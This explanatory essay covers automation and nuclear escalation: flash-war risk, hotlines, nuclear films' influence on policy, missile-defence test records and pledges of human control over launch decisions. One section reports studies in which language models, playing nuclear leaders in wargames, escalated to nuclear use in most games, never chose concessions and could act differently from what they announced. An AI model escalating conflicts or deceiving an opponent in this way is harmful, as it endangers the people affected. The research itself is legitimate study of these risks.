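The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses the term "flash war" for the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash, in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. In Foreign Policy (2018) he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that regulators can install on a stock exchange. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania adds that keeping a person in the loop may only delay an escalation, unless there is a way to stop it on all sides at once.

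That goes too far for the simplest case. In the example above, one side can stop the exchange on its own by answering at a low enough multiple. But its officers have to be willing to do so while the other side's software keeps raising the alarm.

The comparison with a market also fails in ways that would make a flash war worse than a flash crash. An exchange has one operator that can stop all trading on it and cancel bad trades afterwards, as American exchanges did with thousands of trades that day. A falling price attracts buyers, who stop the fall for their own profit, but nobody would profit in the same way from stopping a war.

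In other respects it is less likely. Trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, while the American and Soviet systems still needed officers to raise an alert and leaders to order a launch. Aircraft and submarines also take minutes or hours to move, however fast the software is. The analogy fits best in areas such as missile defence and cyber operations, where computers already act by themselves within seconds and a mistake could start a crisis that people would then have to manage.

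Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing artificial intelligence could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, even if people still decide whether to launch.

### Language models as opposing leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how software might behave on both sides of a crisis. Payne had three large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

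In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne adapted them from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". The player who chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. Others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead won.

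Payne also added accidents. Once a player reached the nuclear part of the ladder, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace the player's choice with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. Only the affected player knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it reached the "tactical use" level or above | Strategic threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
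| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that there were threats of a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities, in 76 per cent. News reports repeated the first figure, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the same number for nuclear threats. Both claims appear in the paper, which also says that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games.

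The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards. Two of the higher steps are threats to strike cities, so a player that made such a threat without using a weapon would still count as having used one. Payne mentions three threats of this kind made before anyone had used a weapon.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

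Opponents reduced their own level after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no player ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. In the same scenario about protecting an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, the median of its highest level in each game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale of 1,000, and its share of wins rose from none to 75 per cent. The strength of the coupling therefore depended on both the rules and the model.

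### What the games can and cannot show

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an unsigned post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the accidents in Payne's games could only make a move more aggressive. Real accidents can also make forces less ready, as when a message fails to arrive. The 46 accidents in the games caused two of the three all-out wars, which ended those games at once, so players never had a chance to explain or repair the worst accidents. The objection is sound for the figures on all-out war but matters less for tactical nuclear use, which was too common for a few accidents to explain.

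The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, Payne told the players that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another prompt, he told them that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory tried a similar game with free-form moves and no assigned goal. The two sides found ways out of the conflict, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then instructed that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. They conclude that the goals in the game may cause escalation more than the models do, but stress that a few runs cannot settle the question. The calm game between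 two copies of GPT-5.2 suggests that both the goals and the models matter.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published strategy, which contains a lot of Schelling and Kahn on threats but much less on accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave. Payne largely agrees, and writes that nobody proposes giving such models the launch decision.

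Reporting the share of games with a nuclear strike also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. The games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would contain at least one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 crisis scenarios. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and the highest rate of actual strikes for any model was 1.9 per cent. At that rate, about 45 per cent of 31-decision games would contain a strike.

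Jensen and colleagues also found that when they sent each escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the prompts. A leader who asked such an adviser twice might get two different recommendations. Touchent found, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. That study used a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching was always the winning move, so the gap measures the effect of language more than good judgement.

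OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models that Payne tested. Newer ones may behave differently, and 21 games were too few to give precise rates even for the models tested. The finding most likely to last is that the same model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, so a reassuring test without time pressure is weak evidence of how a model will advise under a deadline. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that the security researcher James Johnson also warned that such systems could amplify each other's responses.

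### Links between people

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev had his last message read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. In *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, both released the next year, the president talks to the Soviet leader by telephone. The real link used teleprinters. Officials preferred written messages because they would give leaders time to think and make translation mistakes less likely.

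In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* by mistake. American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft towards it while Soviet ships watched from nearby. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers could have seen the aircraft without knowing why they were flying. An explanation like this lowers the other side's multiple.

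A real attacker could also use the hotline to promise that no attack is coming. It helps most when a leader can make a claim that the other side can check, such as where a group of aircraft is going. Advance notice of missile tests works the same way. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, including the launch site and target area. One missile that flies as announced is reassuring, and nobody could disguise an attack by hundreds of missiles as a test.

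Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and aides activated his nuclear briefcase before officers saw that the rocket was heading out to sea.

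The two countries tried a closer arrangement at the end of 1999, when they feared that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900 and produce false warnings. About 20 Russian officers came to an air force base in Colorado Springs, where they sat beside American officers and watched the same American warning data, with a direct line to Moscow. On New Year's Eve the sensors detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya, and the officers could see together that the missiles threatened neither country. The date change caused no false alarm.

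The officers in Colorado shared data but could not fire anything. If the displays had been wrong, a Russian officer could have telephoned Moscow and asked whether Russia's own radars showed the same thing. Software that raised both countries' alerts from a shared feed would have removed that check. One false entry would have reached both countries at once, and each would have seen the other's alert as confirmation.

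In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would exchange warning data around the clock. The two governments then disagreed about taxes and legal liability, and later about many other issues, and the centre never opened.

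## What the films changed in policy and opinion

*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* both show the American president telephoning his Soviet counterpart, but they cannot have inspired the hotline, which opened the year before either film came out. Kennedy had ordered code locks for NATO's nuclear weapons even earlier, so the films cannot have caused that measure either.

A film can have influenced a decision only if the decision-makers had already seen it or heard about it. Good evidence of influence would also show that they had the film in mind, and a document from the time is better evidence of this than a memory from decades later. The best-known claims vary a good deal in how well they meet this standard.

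| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* made Reagan ask about hackers | A dated list of films he saw, and later accounts of a meeting | Fairly strong |
| *WarGames* led to the 1984 directive on computer security | The order of events, and drafts that never mention the film | Moderate |
| *The Day After* (1983) changed Reagan's nuclear policy | A diary entry about his feelings | Weak |
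| Science fiction turned the public against autonomous weapons | A survey experiment with 1,000 Americans | Weak, except for heavy viewers |

### *WarGames* and NSDD-145

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The defence news site TWZ takes the date from the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. Reagan told his national security advisers the plot and then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" This account is from *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, as quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016). Vessey looked into it, and according to Common Dreams' *Picturing Armageddon*, the answer was that "the problem is much worse than you think".

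The surviving documents begin that August, when Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff gathered a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 order on protecting government communications. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after the screening. A CIA officer described its work in a note dated 7 September, attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had written the first version. The officer warned that adding "automated information systems", meaning computers, to the order significantly changed its scope, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

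Computers therefore entered the policy in the summer when Reagan asked his question. The timing is consistent with the question having prompted the rewrite, but neither the note nor the draft mentions the film, the question or Vessey.

The timing alone is weak evidence that the screening led officials to rewrite the 1977 order. If they had been equally likely to start in any month of Reagan's eight years in office, the chance of their starting within three months of the screening would be about 3 per cent. But Reagan watched a film at Camp David most weekends, so anyone who compared all those films with his decisions would probably find several such pairs by chance. The conversation with Vessey is the main reason to think this pair was more than coincidence, but it is the part of the account for which no document from the time has come to light.

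Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), ordered agencies to protect their systems against interception and "unauthorized electronic access". It named foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the likely intruders, and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the work. Officials were to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, the weakness David Lightman exploits in *WarGames* when he reaches the missile computer by telephone.

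The published text of the directive, which omits at least one paragraph, does not mention nuclear weapons, missile crews or launch authority. *WarGames* warns that a stranger might get into the military's computers and that no computer should control the missiles. The directive dealt only with the first warning. The government had less to do about the second, since it had never replaced its missile crews with a computer, as the film's engineers do. Reagan also already knew something about launch procedures. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes the "accelerated course in command-and-control" he took in November 1981, which included a flight and a briefing aboard the president's airborne command post.

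The directive's main political consequence was an argument about the NSA, because many in Congress disliked giving a military intelligence agency influence over civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards. GAO had told Congress that February, in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. If *WarGames* did start this process, it helped to create American policy on computer security but did not change the rules for launching missiles.

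### The president's diary

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew about 100 million viewers in November 1983. Reagan had watched an advance copy in October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Revkin's *Between a Hot Movie and Trump's "Golden Dome," a Reality Check* reproduces the entry. It is better evidence of a film's effect on Reagan than any document about *WarGames*, because he wrote it himself on the day and named the film.

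Reagan's diary entry on *The Day After* is weak evidence that the film changed his policy. He drew the lesson that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war, which he already believed. Some writers credit the film with softening his language towards Moscow and encouraging his 1986 meeting with Gorbachev in Iceland, but he had other reasons to seek talks, including the reports of Soviet alarm during Able Archer. Revkin thinks the film also increased his enthusiasm for missile defence, but Reagan had announced that programme seven months before he saw the film.

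### What officials said in reply

*WarGames* was unusual, because governments have more often responded to nuclear films by disputing their accuracy. In 1959 the United States Information Agency, the government's publicity service abroad, gave its staff guidance about *On the Beach*, in which fallout from a nuclear war slowly kills everyone in Australia. According to Common Dreams, the agency called the film scientifically inaccurate and advised that an ordinary basement would give enough protection in the southern hemisphere, if people there needed any at all.

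*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* each carry a notice stating the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent events like those depicted. Common Dreams, citing The New Yorker, reports that a former deputy defence secretary said nothing could be further from the truth than the idea that someone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president's approval.

He was wrong, because Eisenhower's advance permission for a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons was still in force. *Dr. Strangelove* exaggerated too. General Ripper commands only one base and attacks when nobody has attacked the United States, and no instructions allowed that. Because the instructions were secret, the public could not tell which parts of the reassurance to believe.

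Before *The Day After* aired, the Pentagon pressed the film-makers to show the Soviets firing first, then refused them its footage of nuclear explosions. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger complained that the country risked making policy by scaring itself to death.

The Missile Defense Agency, which is responsible for the interceptors in *A House of Dynamite*, wrote an internal memo about the film on 16 October 2025, eight days before Netflix released it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Frets Over 'A House of Dynamite' Doomsday Scenario* (2025) made the memo public. According to the part of that report reprinted in The Japan Times (2025), the memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" when the subject came up. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix's nuclear war movie 'A House of Dynamite'* adds that staff were to be ready to "address false assumptions".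 The agency wrote that the interceptors' failure was meant to entertain, and that real tests had produced very different results. It also used the film to argue for missile defences, writing that the plot "highlights that deterrence can fail". The screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, replied that the film's portrayal is accurate.

*WarGames* may have got a better reception because its warning suited the NSA, which wrote the first draft of the new policy and stood to gain a larger role from it. The Missile Defense Agency accepted the part of *A House of Dynamite* that justified its work and disputed the part that reflected badly on it. This explanation is a guess based on two cases, but it fits them better than the idea that officials respond to the most convincing film.

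### One set of interceptors, five success rates

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to collide with warheads in space. In *A House of Dynamite*, a deputy national security adviser says the interceptors have succeeded in 61 per cent of tests, and the defence secretary calls that a coin toss. The agency's memo put the figure at 100 per cent "for more than a decade", while critics put it at 55 per cent.

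| Figure | Source | Tests it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The agency's 2025 memo | Tests since the last failure, in July 2013: four hits out of four |
| 65% | The agency's method of counting, extended to 2023 | 13 hits in 20 attempts since 1999 |
| 61% | The film | Unexplained, but 11 out of 18 would give it |
| 55% | American Physical Society | 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999 |
| 50% | The film's defence secretary | An angry rounding-down of 61% |

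The Missile Defense Agency's official record, *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), reports 12 successes in 19 attempts. A hit in December 2023, which American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) called the programme's thirteenth, brings the total to 13 in 20. The agency's list marks only 11 of the tests up to 2021 as hits, but the agency probably reached 12 by counting a 2019 test twice, because two interceptors flew in it and both struck something.

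The American Physical Society (2025) counts each test once. Its total of 11 also depends on counting a 2006 test as a failure, because the interceptor struck the target but did not destroy it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* quotes the Pentagon's testing director, who scored that test as "a hit, but not a kill". Counting it as a failure is fairer, since an interceptor is meant to destroy the warhead.

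Nobody in the film explains the 61 per cent figure. The physicists' count becomes 11 out of 18, or 61 per cent, if it leaves out two failed tests in which the interceptor never left its silo, although the screenwriter may have found the number some other way. Leaving those tests out makes sense for measuring how often an interceptor hits once it is flying, but for a city under attack, a failed launch has the same effect as a miss.

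The 100 per cent figure is accurate but not very informative. An agency that counts only the tests since its last failure will report a perfect record whenever its latest test succeeded. Four hits in a row would happen about 9 per cent of the time even if the true rate were only 55 per cent. The agency could reasonably answer that engineers fixed the faults behind the earlier failures, so recent tests are a better guide. But the physicists note that the deployed interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle (the part that hits the warhead), each with a different record. The latest test used an upgraded version.

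All the figures come from tests that were easier than a real attack. The crews knew when the target would fly, the sun lit it brightly in every successful test, and no test included realistic decoys. Senator Markey (2025) raised some of these points in a letter asking the defence secretary for the data behind the memo. The usual complaint about decoys applies less to the film's attack, however. Grego (2025), who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and helped to write the physicists' report, points out in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* that a single missile without decoys is about the simplest attack possible. The test record is therefore more relevant to the film's attack than to a Russian one.

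If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, two will both miss 20 per cent of the time, so the film's outcome is unlucky but quite plausible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What 'A House of Dynamite' Gets Right and Wrong About Missile Defense* (2025) says that the real system would fire more than two. On the same assumptions, four would all miss only 4 per cent of the time, but a shared fault would invalidate this calculation, as it would for the layers of Reagan's missile shield. In three of the tests, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket, as one does in the film.

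### Young and Carpenter's experiment

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for the website Good Authority.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered the film questions first and half answered them last. If thinking of such films makes people more afraid of autonomous weapons, the first group should have been more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter also compared answers to questions that used the phrase "killer robots" with answers to questions that did not.

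Neither the reminder nor the phrase made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill.

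The experiment is good evidence against the accusation that the campaign's name frightens people who would otherwise not care, but weaker evidence that films have no effect. With 500 people in each group and a yes-or-no answer, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of about nine percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. A question about *The Terminator* is also a much weaker stimulus than the film itself, and most Americans in both groups had known its images for years. The devoted viewers may have chosen to watch more films about intelligent machines because they already distrusted such machines. Surveys on other technologies have found similar links between viewing and attitudes, with the same uncertainty about which came first.

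Other research has tested how arguments, rather than films, affect opinion. Michael Horowitz wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested the effect of worries about accidents, responsibility for them, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Nobody seems to have tested whether a film about a computer launching nuclear missiles changes what people think about nuclear command.

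Films may have more influence on specialists than on the public. Paul Scharre, the analyst who warned of a "flash war", has written that he is continually struck by how much the *Terminator* films affect the debate on autonomous weapons (quoted by the Estonian research centre ICDS, 2018). *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study of British MPs, introduces the subject with the doomsday machine, Skynet and WOPR before discussing Perimeter. The films supply familiar examples, but a writer can use Skynet to get a reader's attention without believing that it is a likely danger.

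### Do killer computers distract from duller dangers?

Critics say these films draw attention to the wrong problem. The real false alarms came from the moon, a test program, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds, and none involved a computer with aims of its own. A president with six minutes to decide and bad data on the screen could order a launch by mistake even if every machine works as designed. Timnit Gebru, an artificial intelligence researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, says that pop culture has a "huge power" to shape people's thinking. If so, viewers who learned about the subject from *The Terminator* may look for a rebellious machine and overlook the risk from a tired officer following a checklist.

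This is a fair criticism of Skynet and, in part, of *Colossus*. It does not fit *Fail Safe*, in which a component breaks, or the first half of *WarGames*, in which officers mistake a simulation for an attack. *A House of Dynamite* has no villainous computer and is about the short decision time that the critics want people to notice.

Supporters of the films argue that few people would otherwise think about launch procedures. The films give campaigners an occasion to explain them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite* begins by explaining that the United States has falsely detected a nuclear attack before. Real incidents can also put the subject in the news, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did.

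Filmmakers cannot control what audiences conclude, however. In *A Pod of Dynamite* (2025), a podcast discussion of *A House of Dynamite*, the arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Scott LaFoy agreed that viewers were likely to misread the film, though LaFoy liked it and Lewis did not. LaFoy expected it to be most people's reference point for missile defence for the next few years. Revkin feared that President Trump would take it as an argument for Golden Dome. RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025), by contrast, suggested that the film might do a public service by reviving interest in defending the country against missiles, but Grego warned viewers against concluding that a little more spending on missile defence would make them safe.

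The films probably do more good than harm to public understanding, because attention to a fictional computer does not seem to have replaced any wider discussion of decision times. They are a much less reliable way to get a particular policy adopted.

Another test may come from Denis Villeneuve's film of Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), which Common Dreams described in 2026 as being in pre-production. In the book, North Korea launches a missile at Washington, the interceptors miss, and the president retaliates. The American missiles have to cross Russia to reach their targets. The Russians see them on inaccurate satellites, cannot reach the president, and conclude that they are under attack. The machines have no aims of their own in this story either. The Missile Defense Agency may respond to the film with another memo.

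## Promises to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

Since 2022, at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have publicly promised that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) prompted most of these statements, because software can now do much more of the assessment of a warning than it could during the Cold War. None of the promises is a treaty, and their wording differs enough that a system could satisfy one and break another.

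### The wording and its legal force

| Who and when | What they promised or asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Government policy |
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy that a president can change alone |
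| Britain, France and the United States, joint paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political statement |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An understanding between leaders, with nothing signed |
| US Congress, defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
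| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | A demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| India, 19 October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement to a UN committee |
| 75 parties to the nuclear-ban treaty, 4 December 2026 | A call on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control | Not binding on those states |

The American statute is harder to undo than the other promises, because a president cannot repeal it without Congress. But it is much weaker than a bill that Senator Markey and three members of the House proposed in 2023, which would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That bill did not pass. The statute, which became law in December 2024, sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. The Johnson cases suggest that judges would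 be reluctant to enforce it anyway.

The promise Biden and Xi made in Peru is the narrowest in the table, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The British, French and American promise also covers the actions that inform the decision and carry it out. McKittrick's original scheme in *WarGames*, in which the president gives the order and a computer launches the missiles, would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording. It would break the three-country promise and conflict with the policy Congress adopted, because no person would carry out the order.

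North Korea, by contrast, passed a law in September 2022 under which a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would fire or officers would follow a plan written beforehand.

### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the UN resolution. The First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament, approved it in autumn 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) adds the United States and Russia. The General Assembly then adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global governance of the AI nuclear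 nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against.

France therefore opposed the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control that France had already promised to maintain. China had affirmed the principle a year earlier but did not support the resolution either. One reason may be that the resolution asks for more than the promises do. It covers command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines under which those systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell international forums how they put this into practice, so other governments could judge the arrangements.

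Some countries that shared the aim had reservations. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have put more emphasis on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear states and that those states had rejected it anyway.

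The American delegation voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". It had voted for a similar text in 2024. The objection is to international rules and is compatible with keeping people in charge of American weapons.

In May 2026 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, held a review conference. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reported that several governments found the first draft of the final document too weak on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that a mention of human control of nuclear weapons in the first draft was missing from the fourth. The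 conference did not agree on a final document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, describe broad early support for the wording on human control, including from the Non-Aligned Movement and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no one can delegate the decision to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and negotiators removed it. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That goes further than the evidence. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and one objection can be enough at a conference that works by consensus. But the American delegation said it was ready to accept the fourth draft, so it did not consider the missing sentence reason enough to object.

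India made its statement that October, when the First Committee returned to nuclear weapons. Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times (2026). He also said that India was prepared to turn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement. He described human control as a principle and did not offer to put it into a legal arrangement.

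The 75 states made their call at the end of a week-long conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Because none of the 75 has nuclear weapons, their call can add to the pressure on the nuclear-armed states but cannot bind them.

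### Russia's position

Russia has called the promise unnecessary, but it has accepted the idea of human control in other settings. In an official paper on military AI, it described human control over weapons as "an important constraint". The paper, which covers weapons in general, requires that either a human operator or "the upper-level control system" be able to change how a weapon is operating or switch it off. That upper-level system could itself be a machine. *No New Rules Needed*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, calls the Russian view of human oversight minimalist.

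Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Perimeter, as Khalin describes it, is consistent with that doctrine. A president who switched on its automatic mode would be deciding in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, so Russia could truthfully say that its president decides, even though the president would have delegated the decision to a machine. The Biden-Xi wording has the same gap because it does not specify when a human must decide. To close the gap, a promise would have to require that the decision come after the warning of an attack.

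### What a human decision requires

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that governments broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. At its weakest, the promise means only that no nuclear weapon is launched unless a person approves it. That still rules out the lower half of the four-step scale, where a weapon fires if nobody responds. Anyone who wants the promise to rule out more has to define when an approval counts as a real decision.

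A human decision requires time, but no set number of minutes is enough in every case. Petrov's five minutes were enough because he had only one question to answer and knew his equipment well. In six minutes, a president must also choose among strike plans that he may hardly have studied. A president who could safely postpone his answer would have the time he needs, however short the procedure. A promise that included enough time to think would rule out launch on warning, at least against missiles from submarines close to shore. The existing promises do not mention time, which helps to explain why governments that keep the launch-on-warning option can make them.

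Independent information matters too, and adding people to the room does not provide it if they all read the same display. Three advisers who rely on the same software do not give a minister three independent opinions.

A president is free to refuse to launch, but missile crews are not, since the military trains them to obey a valid order and would punish a refusal. The "positive human actions" in the American statute therefore protect only the chance for a second message to reach the crews in time.

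Britain's arrangements are a difficult case. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The commander opens it only after concluding that this has happened. The person with launch authority is then probably dead, and wrote the instructions without knowing anything about the attack. Even so, the submarine's officers have days to look for other evidence that Britain has been destroyed, and no device launches the missiles if they do nothing. A prime minister writing the letter knows less than a president looking at a warning screen, but the officers who act on it are much better placed to discover a mistake.

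### How AI could improve the warning

AI might strengthen human control by giving leaders better warnings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways to do this, each corresponding to a recorded false alarm. Software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. It might have recognised the falling rocket body that caused a false radar warning in October 1979. A program that compares a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles might have rejected the sunlight that triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. Another that looks for unusual patterns in equipment readings might have caught the faulty chip that caused a false alarm in 1980.

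In the earlier example of a single sensor, 990 of about 101,000 warnings were real. Suppose such software rejects nine in ten of the false alarms and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the real warnings. That leaves about 970 real warnings and 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a warning is real rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, but 20 more real attacks are missed. The chance is still far below the 67 per cent that justified retaliation in the Perimeter example. To reach that with one sensor, the program would have to reject more than 99.5 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real warnings.

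Better software could also halve the roughly ten minutes that officers need before the president can start deciding. He would then have about 11 minutes instead of six, but only if the procedure reserved the extra time for him. Planners might instead use it to prepare more options or to launch earlier. The time saved would also come from the minutes in which officers now compare the raw data.

Agahi accepts that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. Officers in 1960 could not have learned from radar that Khrushchev was in New York. A program could also be given news reports, but without records of real attacks it could not learn how much weight to give such facts.

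### How AI could hollow out the decision

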